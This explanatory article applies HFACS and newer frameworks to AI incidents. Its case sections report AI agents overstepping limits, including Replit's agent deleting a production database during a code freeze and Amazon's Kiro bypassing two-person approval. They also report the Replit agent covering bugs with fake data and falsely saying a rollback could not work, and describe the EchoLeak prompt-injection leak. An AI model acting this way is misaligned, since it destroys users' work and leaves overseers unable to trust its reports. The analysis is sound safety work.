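# Applying HFACS and other safety-science cause classification systems to AI incidents

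## What is HFACS, and how is an accident coded with it?

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a list of 19 categories, arranged in four levels, that investigators use to classify the causes of an accident. The bottom level covers unsafe acts by the people operating the system, usually pilots. The levels above it cover, in order, the preconditions that made those acts more likely, failures of supervision, and the influence of the organisation as a whole. Scott Shappell of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Douglas Wiegmann of the University of Illinois developed HFACS in the 1990s for US naval aviation. Analysts have since applied it to railways, shipping, road traffic and, recently, incidents that involve artificial intelligence (AI). To code an accident, an analyst assigns each cause in the incident report to one of the categories.

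The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights, and damage to property or the environment. Examples of AI incidents include a self-driving car crash and a series of unlawful rejections by a program that screens job applicants. Many of the systems involved are learned systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so when one goes wrong there may be no faulty line of code to find. Some are also AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions with tools such as browsers, code and accounts, so a mistake can do damage before anyone sees it.

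People who study AI incidents look to aviation because it faced a similar problem earlier. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, cite an estimate that human error plays some part in 70 to 80% of aviation accidents, but consider the figure nearly useless. Most accident databases were not based on a theory of error, so nobody could work out remedies from the records. "Pilot error" explained little about a crash, just as "the model made a mistake" explains little about an AI incident. HFACS gives investigators a shared vocabulary and directs them to also examine the people responsible for training, scheduling and funding. It also has some history with automation. Lv, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors*, point to the 2018 automated-driving crash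 in Tempe, Arizona, where investigators found a distracted operator as well as weak risk assessment and oversight. They also warn that HFACS works poorly in automated settings, where people come to depend on a machine or misjudge how far to trust it.

### Active failures and latent conditions

HFACS is based on the psychologist James Reason's distinction between active failures and latent conditions, which he first developed for operators of nuclear power plants. An active failure is an act or omission close in time to the accident, usually by the person at the controls. For example, a pilot flying in cloud stops scanning the instruments. A latent condition (Shappell and Wiegmann write "latent failure") is a weakness that managers or designers created, often long before the accident, that makes an active failure more likely or its effects worse. It can go unnoticed for years.

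Reason's Swiss cheese model describes how these combine. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a paper on medical mishaps, gives its usual form, in which a series of barriers stands between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Every barrier has holes that open and close at random, and harm follows when they line up, so an accident is largely bad luck. In the version that Shappell and Wiegmann use, the slices are the four levels of a working organisation, and a hole at a higher level helps to make the holes below it.

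Their example starts with the organisation and ends with the crew. Money gets tight, and the organisation cuts training and flying hours. Supervisors then have only under-practised crews to send on difficult flights. Those crews communicate badly, and under pressure somebody makes an error that a better-prepared crew would have avoided or caught. This account treats the accident as a sequence, so *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes Reason's model as a chain-of-event model, along with the domino model of the 1930s. Some people criticise this family of models.

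Reason did not list the holes an investigator should look for, so Shappell and Wiegmann compiled a list. They built their first version, the Taxonomy of Unsafe Operations, from more than 300 naval aviation accidents in the files of the US Naval Safety Center, then refined it with material from the Army, the Air Force and the civil authorities. The Navy and Marine Corps began using the original version in 1997. By 2000 analysts had applied HFACS to about 1,000 military accidents.

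### The nineteen categories

Shappell and Wiegmann listed 17 HFACS categories in 2000. *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2006) uses 19, because the later version adds the physical and technological environments to the preconditions.

| Level | Category | What belongs there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe acts: errors | Decision error | The action goes as intended, but the plan is wrong for the situation |
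| | Skill-based error | A lapse of attention, memory or technique in a well-practised action |
| | Perceptual error | A misjudgement of distance, height or speed when the senses have poor or misleading information |
| Unsafe acts: violations | Routine violation | Habitual rule-bending that those in charge tolerate |
| | Exceptional violation | An isolated breach, untypical of the person, that management does not condone |
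| Preconditions | Adverse mental state | Mental fatigue, distraction, overconfidence, lost awareness of the situation |
| | Adverse physiological state | Illness, intoxication, lack of oxygen, spatial disorientation |
| | Physical or mental limitation | The task demands more sight, skill or time than the operator has |
| | Crew resource management | Poor communication or coordination within the crew, or between crew and ground |
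| | Personal readiness | Turning up unfit for duty, for instance short of rest |
| | Physical environment | Weather, terrain, lighting, heat, vibration |
| | Technological environment | The design of controls, displays, checklists and automation |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision | Too little training, guidance or oversight |
| | Planned inappropriate operations | Schedules or crew pairings that put people at unacceptable risk |
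| | Failure to correct a known problem | A supervisor knows of a deficiency and lets it continue |
| | Supervisory violation | A supervisor wilfully disregards a rule |
| Organisational influences | Resource management | Senior decisions about staff, money and equipment |
| | Organisational climate | Chain of command, policies, and the unwritten rules that replace them |
| | Operational process | Tempo, quotas, incentives, procedures and the monitoring of risk |

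To classify an unsafe act, the coder must know what the person intended. An error is authorised behaviour that fails to achieve its aim, while a violation is a wilful disregard of the rules.

Investigators often call decision errors "honest mistakes". The pilot correctly carries out a bad plan, perhaps because he misread an emergency and applied the wrong procedure, chose to fly through a line of storms instead of around it, or had to invent a procedure because none existed. Skill-based errors occur in actions that take hardly any conscious thought. Shappell and Wiegmann's classic example is a crew so absorbed in a burnt-out warning light that nobody notices the aircraft descending, as happened to an airliner over the Florida Everglades in 1972. Perceptual errors are responses to misleading perceptions. For example, a pilot flying at night over dark, featureless ground can feel higher than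 he is. HFACS codes the illusion as an adverse physiological state, one level up, and the pilot's response to it as the error.

Speeding illustrates the two kinds of violation, routine and exceptional. A driver who always does 64 in a 55 mph zone where the police ignore anything under 65 commits a routine violation. Shappell and Wiegmann want an investigator who finds one to search up the supervisory chain for whoever is failing to enforce the rule. Doing 105 in the same zone is exceptional because it is out of character and nobody in authority would tolerate it, not because of the speed itself. The two are hard to tell apart after an accident, and Shappell and colleagues merged them in their own count because most investigation files lacked the detail to separate them.

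Other category boundaries are also not obvious. When a pilot breaks the rules on rest before a flight, the breach is coded as a personal readiness problem rather than a violation, because it happens outside the cockpit and affects the flight indirectly. When a supervisor tolerates bad behaviour, this is coded as failure to correct a known problem, and counts as a supervisory violation only if a specific rule forbade it.

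### Coding a single accident

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) sets out the procedure for military investigators in four steps.

1. Find all the causes. The investigator reconstructs the sequence of events, picks out each abnormal event, and asks why it took place and which conditions allowed it.
2. Relate the causes to one another. Some latent conditions lead straight to the operator's act, others create a hazard that influences it, and a few only make the injuries or damage worse.
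3. Assign codes to the active failure and to each latent condition.
4. Write a statement for every code that ties it to the evidence. If the statement is hard to write, the code probably does not belong.

The department wants investigators to settle the causes before they open the list of codes, because people tend to find what is on a list. Investigators may generally use as many or as few codes as the evidence supports. However, every unsafe act must have at least one precondition attached to the individual, and an operator's deliberate breach of the rules takes only one of the three codes for such breaches.

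In January 1982, an airliner began its takeoff from Washington in icing conditions. The first officer indicated that the engine instruments did not look normal, but the captain repeatedly rebuffed him and continued with too little thrust. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the Potomac River, killing both pilots and many of the passengers. Shappell and Wiegmann use the crash to illustrate one HFACS category, planned inappropriate operations. The other codes below come from applying their definitions to the facts they give.

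The unsafe act is the captain's decision to continue. It is a decision error because he did what he intended, but the plan was wrong. It would be a violation if he had knowingly broken a rule that required him to stop, but nothing in the account shows that he did. The preconditions cover why the act happened. The first officer had the right information but it did not change the decision, which is a failure of crew resource management. The ice is coded under physical environment. Both men died, so a coder who added overconfidence would be guessing at a state of mind from its result.

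The supervisory question is why these two were flying together. Very senior, domineering captains and junior, unassertive co-pilots tend to communicate badly. Under HFACS, scheduling such a pair is a "planned inappropriate operation." Shappell and Wiegmann think the pairing likely contributed to the accident, though they concede that the official report did not specifically address it.

At the organisational level, they add that the accident revealed several training and staffing problems, but they don't say what these were. Training and staffing come under resource management if the airline's senior managers made the decisions. If a line supervisor failed to train a crew, the same shortfall is coded one level down, as inadequate supervision. Lv and colleagues call this overlap between levels a persistent weakness of HFACS. As a result of the missing details and the overlap, the coding is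 well supported at the lowest level, where the events of the takeoff are known, but gets steadily more conjectural towards the top.

### Counting codes across many accidents

HFACS is most useful for counting causes across many accidents, since coding a single accident adds little to a good narrative. Shappell and colleagues applied it to US commercial flying from 1990 to 2002, using the 1,020 accidents in which official investigators had found an error by the crew or its supervisors. Six flight instructors, each with at least 1,000 flying hours and about 16 hours of HFACS training, did the coding. At least two of them coded each accident separately, agreeing more than 85% of the time, and then settled their differences. Human factors specialists checked the results and changed fewer than 5% of the codes.

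Of the 1,020 accidents, 56.5% involved skill-based errors, 36.7% decision errors, 23.1% violations and 6.5% perceptual errors. The physical environment, including weather and light, played a part in 58%. Supervisory and organizational causes were rare. Inadequate supervision appeared in 3.5% of accidents, operational process in 4.9%, resource management in four accidents, and failure to correct a known problem in none.

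A safety agency can use the details to choose remedies. Crew resource management failed in 18.8% of the accidents involving large air carriers and 8.9% of those involving commuter and air-taxi operators. More than 60% of the carriers' failures happened in flight, in coordination and monitoring, while more than 80% of the commuters' failures happened before takeoff, in planning and briefing, so a single training course for both groups would miss one kind of failure. Among commuter accidents, the odds of a violation were about five times as high in poor visibility as in clear daylight, and nearly a third of the poor-visibility violations were pilots deliberately entering cloud while operating under the rules for visual flight. More practice at handling the aircraft is unlikely to prevent those violations.

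Comparing counts over time also tests whether remedies work. In this case, the mix of errors hardly changed over 13 years, apart from a slight rise in violations. Shappell and colleagues concluded that safety efforts had made little difference to any particular type of error.

The low counts for supervision and organisation may mean that airlines were well run, or that few investigators looked for causes at those levels. The counts cannot separate the two explanations, because the researchers told the coders to classify only causes that the official investigators had already named. If an investigator considered only what happened in the cockpit, the coders had nothing to classify under supervision or organisation. Shappell and Wiegmann had themselves said that organisational errors often go unnoticed by safety professionals.

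### Finer codes in the military version

The nineteen categories are coarse for planning a remedy. "Adverse mental state" covers both a tired pilot and an arrogant one, who need different treatment. The armed services have therefore split the categories into smaller codes called nano-codes, and version 8.0 has 101 of them in 18 groups. PC307 is fatigue, for which investigators are asked to establish the person's hours awake and asleep over the previous 72 hours. PC206 is overconfidence, which requires strong evidence that the person misjudged things in a way that a reasonable person would not have. Each group begins with a question, such as whether a supervisor knowingly deviated from a rule, so that investigators can find a code without browsing the whole list.

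The revision also sorts errors into two groups, performance or skill-based errors and errors of judgement and decision-making. Perceptual error no longer has its own group. Misjudging a changing environment is now an error of judgement, and spatial disorientation is a physiological condition. Violations have become "known deviations", with separate codes for a work-around, for a widespread habit that a unit has come to accept, and for indiscipline. The work-around code covers people who depart from procedure in good faith, perhaps because the unit lacked people or equipment, which was hard to express under the term "wilful disregard". Training has its own groups among both the preconditions and the organisational influences.

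Finer codes do not remove the overlap between levels. In the Potomac case, a captain brushing aside his first officer could fall under PP101, ineffective team resource management, a precondition whose definition includes intimidation by rank. It could equally fall under SI009, rank or position intimidation, a failure of supervision that covers too steep an authority gradient across a crew.

Version 8.0 covers automation with code PE205, "Automated System Created a Hazardous Condition", one of eight codes for the technological environment. It applies when the design, reliability, logic or some other aspect of an automated system degraded a person's performance and so led to a hazard or an unsafe act. An investigator who uses it must also ask which organisational codes explain how the equipment came to be there, for example a decision to buy something unsuitable. The code treats the automated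 system as part of the operator's surroundings, like glare or a badly placed switch. The department's investigators decide separately which failures were human and which were equipment failures, and the codes for unsafe acts describe only what a person did.

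## How has HFACS been adapted to incidents involving AI agents?

Coding an automated system as part of the operator's surroundings makes sense when an autopilot confuses its crew. But an AI agent chooses and carries out its own steps, so in many incidents it is doing the pilot's job. Researchers who want a scheme like HFACS for agents have put the agent in the pilot's place and written new categories for it.

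A separate line of research uses language models to apply ordinary HFACS to aviation reports, as Plioutsias and Sarkar (2026) do in *Automating HFACS-Based Mishap Analysis Using AI-Assisted Text Classification*. In *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) trained a small model to code US general-aviation accidents on only the two lowest levels of HFACS. The model gave the exact set of codes for 18% of the test reports and at least one correct code for 88%.

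Searches of preprints and the web found no published study that applies the unmodified HFACS categories to a large set of AI incidents. The review *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls AI incident analysis as a whole "nascent".

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents an earlier scheme that relies on public reports alone. The reports come from the AI Incident Database, which draws on news articles. Outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an AI incident, so the coder starts with the system's goal, which is nearly always clear, works out which methods the system probably used, and infers the likely technical failure. In this way the database attributes a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups to "distributional bias". That label does not specify whether the bias came from the text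 the chatbot learned from or from the people who rated its answers.

### Three groups of causes

The framework that Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* is closer to HFACS. They cite HFACS as an example of the structured analysis that aviation has and AI lacks, and like Shappell and Wiegmann they treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. They sort these causes into three groups. System factors are design and development choices that stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular use. Cognitive errors are breakdowns in how the agent handled its inputs and chose its actions. System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are the causes closest to the harm.

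System factors start with training data and feedback. The framework's appendix lists poisoned or false data, sensitive information, material that helps people do harm, and gaps where the agent learned little about a subject. Feedback from human raters can also train an agent toward the wrong goal, such as winning approval instead of being right. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable. The company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem.

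Learning methods, the procedures that adjust a model during training, form another category. A method can make a model memorise personal details or forget something crucial, or it can reinforce a goal that nobody intended. The system prompt, the developer's standing instruction to the model, can be too vague or encourage bad behaviour. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The last category is scaffolding, the code around a model that assembles its inputs, filters its outputs and connects it to tools. If that code passes on only some of a program's error messages, the agent may never find the bug.

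Contextual factors explain why the same agent works well on one occasion and badly on another. Ezell and colleagues divide them into task definition, tools and information. Task definition covers vague instructions, tight limits on time or computing, and conflicts between what the developer and the user want. Tools can be faulty, open to attack, or more powerful than the task requires. They can also be restricted, as when a customer-support agent gives generic advice because the order system limits its requests and it cannot look up the shopper's past orders. Information can be missing, out of date, false or planted by an attacker.

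Cognitive errors fall into four categories. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with a coding assistant that has to add card payments to a website.

- **Observation.** The agent misses relevant information or attends to the wrong things. The assistant overlooks code that already exists and plans a duplicate.
- **Understanding.** The agent misinterprets information or draws conclusions from too little of it. The assistant does not grasp that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly, so it writes no code for that.
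- **Decision-making.** The agent pursues the wrong goal, loses sight of the right one, or picks a poor option. The assistant builds its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available.
- **Action execution.** The agent fails to act, acts incorrectly, or ignores feedback from its tools. The assistant leaves out the code that should deal with errors.

Ezell and colleagues took these four functions from Xing and colleagues (2017), whose report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets out a system for analysing human events in nuclear power plants. The cognitive categories therefore do not come from HFACS, although Reason also started with nuclear operators. HFACS classifies errors by type, such as a lapse in a practised action or a bad plan carried out well, while the four functions classify them by the step at which information processing failed. For example, a pilot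 who misses a warning light and a pilot who fumbles a switch have both made skill-based errors under HFACS, but under the four functions the first is a failure of observation and the second a failure of execution.

An HFACS coder also has to know what the person intended, whereas Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour. They say the term does not imply a human-like mental state, but it is debatable whether the term suits a model.

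The groups overlap. For example, a reward function, the formula that scores an agent's behaviour during training, is part of the system, but it also encodes the goal of a task. Ezell and colleagues tell analysts to put such a factor in whichever group best points to a remedy, or in both. This advice is sensible for fixing one agent but less helpful for counting causes across many incidents, because analysts with different remedies in mind can code the same incident differently.

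### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues test the framework on EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025. Copilot can access a user's email, and researchers at Aim Labs showed that an email containing hidden instructions could lead it to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it. Under the OECD's definitions, the demonstration was a hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The framework covers hazards as well as incidents.

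The system factor is the scaffolding, which did not detect that the input was malicious or that the output would share confidential information with an untrusted outsider. Microsoft has not published the scaffolding's design, so people outside the company cannot tell whether a safeguard failed or no safeguard covered this kind of message.

The contextual factor is that an attacker could put a message in an inbox that Copilot read. Two entries in the appendix apply here, one for an information environment that is open to malicious inputs and one for an environment that includes sensitive data. The combination matters more than either alone, because an agent that reads emails from strangers but has no access to sensitive data has little to leak.

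Ezell and colleagues do not determine which cognitive error Copilot made. It may have failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Under the appendix's entries, mistaking the commands for a request would be a misinterpretation, and complying with a recognised attack would be a wrong choice of priorities. The remedies would probably differ. Separating the user's words more clearly from everything else might prevent a misinterpretation, but it would not help if the model had already made the distinction. Choosing between the two explanations would require activity logs and the model's reasoning traces, which the public advisories do not include.

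An HFACS investigator would also ask who approved Copilot's access to email, what tests they had seen, and whether the people responsible for security had enough time and staff. One of the yes-or-no questions in version 7.0 of the DoD scheme is whether supervision failed "to plan or assess known hazards". Indirect prompt injection was a known hazard, since Greshake and colleagues had published a paper on it in 2023. EchoLeak may have involved no failure of this kind, but an analyst who found one would have nowhere to record it in the three groups.

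### What the framework gains and loses

The table matches the framework to the HFACS levels. Ezell and colleagues do not map one to the other, so these approximate matches are based on comparing the definitions.

| HFACS level | Nearest part of the agent framework | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe acts: errors | Cognitive errors | HFACS sorts by type of error, the framework by the step at which handling of information failed |
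| Unsafe acts: violations | No separate category; closest is decision-making | An agent that ignores a rule is coded as having chosen or ranked its goals badly |
| Preconditions | Contextual factors, and some system factors | Fatigue and illness drop out; training data, system prompts and tool access come in |
| Unsafe supervision | None | No category for whoever oversees the agent or assigns its work |
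| Organisational influences | None | System factors record what a developer built, but not the budget, deadline or policy behind it |

The framework's main advantage is that its categories describe things a developer can change. An engineer can act on "inability to view execution logs" more easily than on "perceptual error." The categories also distinguish incidents that look alike from outside. Ezell and colleagues take an example from Paeth and colleagues (2025), who describe two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle, one following unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A scheme that records only the harm and a broad technical cause could classify both as collisions caused by unfamiliar conditions. In the agent framework, they have different environmental triggers, and one is a failure to detect something while the other is a failure to understand it.

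Some experimental evidence supports giving context its own group. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes tests in which researchers rebuilt security incidents and ran five models in each one. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, none did in 51, and some but not all did in 39. Differences between the replications' environments and tasks explained 75% of the variance in the rate of harm, while differences between models explained 2%. Cognitive errors could still be important, because a weakness shared by all five models would not show up as a difference between them. Root causes explained only 18% of the variance. Incidents with the same cause often ended very differently, so a cause code alone is a weak predictor of harm.

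The missing upper levels are a bigger problem. None of Ezell and colleagues' categories is organisational, although their introduction describes human factors methods as tracing causes from organisational practices through to individual error. The closest category is system factors, which are latent conditions in Reason's sense. Ezell and colleagues define these as "choices", but the appendix entries describe the results of choices, such as poor input filtering or an underspecified prompt.

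The framework classifies the Grok case as a system factor because the system prompt produced the behaviour. News coverage at the time described the change as an "unauthorized modification". If that description is right, a person broke a rule, and the company's process let one person's change reach the public. HFACS has categories for both. If the system prompt is the only cause recorded, the obvious remedy is to correct the prompt, which would not prevent another unauthorised change.

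The adaptation also largely drops the agent's user. In one case that Ezell and colleagues mention, a user gave an agent remote access to a computer, then walked away and forgot the agent was running. It made changes that left the computer unusable. An analyst could code the agent's excessive access and poor decisions, but has no code for the fact that nobody was watching.

The list of causes in a framework also determines what investigators request, so leaving out management can limit the evidence even if the framework is meant for engineers and other people investigate management. Ezell and colleagues derive their list of information from their three groups of causes. The list consists of activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of tools. Documentation might reveal that a test had exposed a weakness before release, but it is unlikely to show who decided to go ahead, or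 why. The count of US commercial accidents already depended on what investigators had chosen to look for, and a scheme without supervisory categories would make any gap in the evidence on supervision permanent.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, fills this gap by having insurers collect evidence on all three of Ezell and colleagues' groups and then examine organisational decisions in a separate step. That step includes asking whether an organisation's routines had made over-reliance on the technology normal. The proposal treats aviation as the gold standard here because aviation investigators almost always study the decisions behind the technical failure. It also notes that causes may lie outside the insured company's own systems. An agent's deployer may rent the model from one firm and the tools from another, so a full account would need to cover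 organisational decisions at each company.

### Classifying what happens between people and agents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, bring the people around the agent back into the analysis. They started with 3,754 records in two public repositories of AI incidents, picked out likely cases, and kept 695 in which an agent failed someone using or encountering it. Without using HFACS, they developed 12 failure modes in three stages from these cases, which they adapted from published guidelines for human-AI interaction.

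They also coded each incident for autonomy. In low-autonomy cases the user took part in each contribution the agent made. In high-autonomy cases the agent led, and the user only delegated, approved or observed. An incident can have several failure modes, so the counts add up to more than 695.

| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| During interaction | Unclear agent role: people do not know they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 88 | 25 |
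| | Unclear provenance: people cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility: users cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control: users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 81 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation: the agent does more than the user asked | 261 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
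| | No timely intervention: people see the problem too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop the agent or pass the task to a person does not work | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair: people cannot undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority: permission for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
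| | Unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency | 54 | 5 |

Every mode appears at both levels of autonomy, but its form differs between them. Wang and colleagues describe a failure of repair at low autonomy that concerned a statement. Microsoft Copilot wrongly presented a German reporter as guilty of offences he had only written about, and the correction lasted just three days. At high autonomy, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire section of a user's disk while clearing one project's temporary files, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

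Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop or undo depends heavily on the agent's setup, not just on the model. They caution that their numbers describe publicly reported cases, not how often each failure occurs. The high-autonomy incidents come mostly from later years, so some of the contrast with low-autonomy incidents may reflect newer products and changes in news coverage. Most of the cases were low-autonomy, so a collection weighted towards autonomous agents might have produced different modes.

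These modes mostly describe how a failure reached people, not what caused it. Wang and colleagues illustrate "no timely intervention" with a coding agent that deleted the main database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. The label is accurate but does not explain why the agent could delete the database at all. It could do so because an access token issued for managing web domains also allowed it to delete data. Ezell and colleagues' category for tools captures that cause better, so the two schemes work well together.

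Neither scheme fully covers a December 2025 outage at Amazon. The company's coding agent, Kiro, was fixing a bug and had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve a change to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues code this as overextension of delegated authority. Ezell and colleagues' framework would probably add excessive tool access and a poor decision. But the outage was at least the second such disruption in a few months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards. If supervisors knew about the weakness after the earlier disruption, an HFACS coder would add "failure to correct a known problem", which has no equivalent in either scheme.

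Wang and colleagues argue that part of the responsibility belongs to whoever configured the deployment, a role that resembles the HFACS supervisor who pairs the wrong crew or sends it on the wrong flight. However, their modes classify the resulting interaction, not the configuration decision. They also left out harms that came solely from corporate data practices or disputes over training data, because these do not arise between an agent and a person. That exclusion follows from their research question, but it means that their counts cannot show how common organisational causes are.

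### Failure modes before deployment

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) presents a method for analysing risks before any incident has happened. It is meant for designers of high-stakes systems in which a person and an AI component work as a team. The method draws on a military model of decision-making in which an actor repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. The designer draws one such loop for the human and one for the machine, and marks each point where information passes between them. At each point the designer lists what could fail, then traces the causes backwards and the effects forwards through the diagram.

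Two sets of questions help to produce the list. One concerns the human's intent: whether the person will use the machine's output as the designer meant, or misuse, abuse or ignore it. The other concerns the machine's behaviour and covers six properties:

- accuracy, how often the output is acceptable;
- bias, whether the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern;
- variability, whether the same input gives the same output;
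- stability, whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output;
- uncertainty, how the system handles doubtful inputs and reports its own confidence;
- robustness, whether performance declines gracefully near the limits of the conditions it was built for.

Larwood and colleagues work through the example of an invented assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. They took the idea from a real event in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly and the assistant recommends a new sequence, but the controller cannot understand it in time. A controller who experiences this repeatedly may start to ignore the assistant (disuse), while another may accept the sequence without understanding it (misuse).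 Tracing backwards, they find two possible causes. The data may lie at the edge of the conditions the assistant can handle, or small changes in the input may keep altering the sequence.

To code an agent's failure as a cognitive error, such as a failure of understanding, an analyst has to infer a hidden step from the output. The machine-behaviour questions avoid this difficulty, because an analyst with access to the system can measure stability by changing the input slightly and running the system again. HFACS has no comparable test because investigators cannot rerun a pilot's decision. But instability in an agent's output only describes its behaviour, so an investigator would still need to find out whether the cause lay in the training data, the scaffolding or somewhere else.

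The human-intent questions cover the operator, whom Ezell and colleagues mostly leave out. Larwood and colleagues address the organisation only in their remedies, where they suggest training, attention to culture, and monitoring for unusual patterns in how operators accept recommendations. They present the method as a starting point that each project should adapt, and they have not used it to code any real incidents.

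## Do HFACS's categories of human error fit what a learned model does wrong?

Ezell and colleagues wrote new categories for AI agents instead of testing the existing HFACS categories. Classifying a real incident with the original categories shows how much of HFACS depends on the operator being human. A coding agent's deletion of a company's database in July 2025 is a good test because the customer and the vendor both described the incident publicly, and researchers have since reconstructed it.

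### The Replit deletion

Replit sells a service that builds software from instructions in ordinary English, which is called "vibe coding". In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, used Replit's agent to build an app that held records of executives and companies. The AI Incident Database keeps The Register's report on his posts under the title *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and false reports, and then that it had deleted his database.

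According to Fortune (2025), a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems was in force at the time. The agent had also been told to show all proposed changes before making them, SFist (2025) reports. By its own count, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

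Software companies normally keep the production database, which serves real users, separate from the one developers experiment on, but Lemkin's app used one database for both. His company's account on the SaaStr website calls this the biggest issue and says nobody there had expected it. It also says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze was only a written instruction to the agent.

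Some details that spread afterwards are wrong or doubtful. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, could not restore the database, but the rollback worked and the data came back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described rollbacks as reversing database changes. It is also unclear what Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters were about. SaaStr links them to the freeze, but in the report in the AI Incident Database his remark follows a complaint about 4,000 invented people, so the warnings may have been about fake data. The agent's message that it had "destroyed months of work" cannot be true of the app, which was at most about nine days old.

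None of these accounts includes the model's name, the command that deleted the records or a full log of the session, so anyone who codes the incident has to do so without them.

### Which unsafe act was it?

According to Fortune, the agent's messages described running unauthorised commands and "panicking" when database queries came back empty. If this is roughly right, the agent took the empty results for a fault and ran commands to repair it. That would support calling it a decision error, because the commands worked as planned but the plan was wrong.

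A skill-based error would be a lapse in something routine. Agents often shorten long conversations to save space, so the freeze may no longer have been in the text the model was working from. OpenClaw, a personal assistant, lost its user's instruction to only suggest deletions this way, and then deleted more than 200 emails. Alternatively, Replit's agent may have run a routine command, such as the app's tests, that erased the records as a side effect. Lemkin later found that Replit could not guarantee that a unit test would run without deleting a database.

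Of HFACS's categories of human error, perceptual error fits worst. The agent could not have mistaken the live database for the test copy, because there was no test copy, although a false query result is a little like a visual illusion.

HFACS defines a violation as a wilful disregard of the rules. The agent broke an explicit rule and admitted it in its messages, but breaking a rule does not by itself show wilfulness. The agent's conduct also fits neither of the two kinds of violation. It was not routine, because those in charge tolerate routine violations and Lemkin objected repeatedly. An exceptional violation is out of character, but the agent broke the freeze again on 20 July, seconds after Lemkin had posted about it.

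The missing log could settle much of this. The codings below follow from the HFACS definitions.

| If the log showed | The coding would be |
| --- | --- |
| Commands to repair the database after empty queries, with no sign that the freeze entered into the choice | Decision error |
| Commands run after the freeze had dropped out of the model's input | Skill-based error (a lapse of memory), plus a precondition if Replit's software had removed it |
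| A test or setup command that erased the records as a side effect | Skill-based error if the danger was visible, otherwise mainly a precondition |
| Queries that came back empty although the records were there | Perceptual error, at a stretch |
| A deletion command after reasoning that acknowledged the freeze and set it aside | Violation, if that reasoning is reliable evidence of intent |

### Which preconditions have a counterpart?

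The technological environment fits agents best of the seven HFACS preconditions. In the Replit case it covers the shared database, the agent's power to change live data, and the lack of a mode in which Lemkin could plan without risking changes. Masad's remedies all changed this environment. Replit began to separate the development and production databases automatically, improved rollbacks and started work on a planning mode. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, and for most apps it can only read a copy. When a user publishes an app, changes to the structure of the development database still carry over to production, but Replit flags those that could remove data and waits for approval.

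Crew resource management has two counterparts, coordination between a user and an agent and coordination among agents. Lemkin and his agent coordinated badly, since he had declared a freeze while the agent had a task that seemed to need a database change. The false statement about rollbacks was also a failure of communication, but it came after the deletion, so it could have worsened the damage but not caused the deletion.

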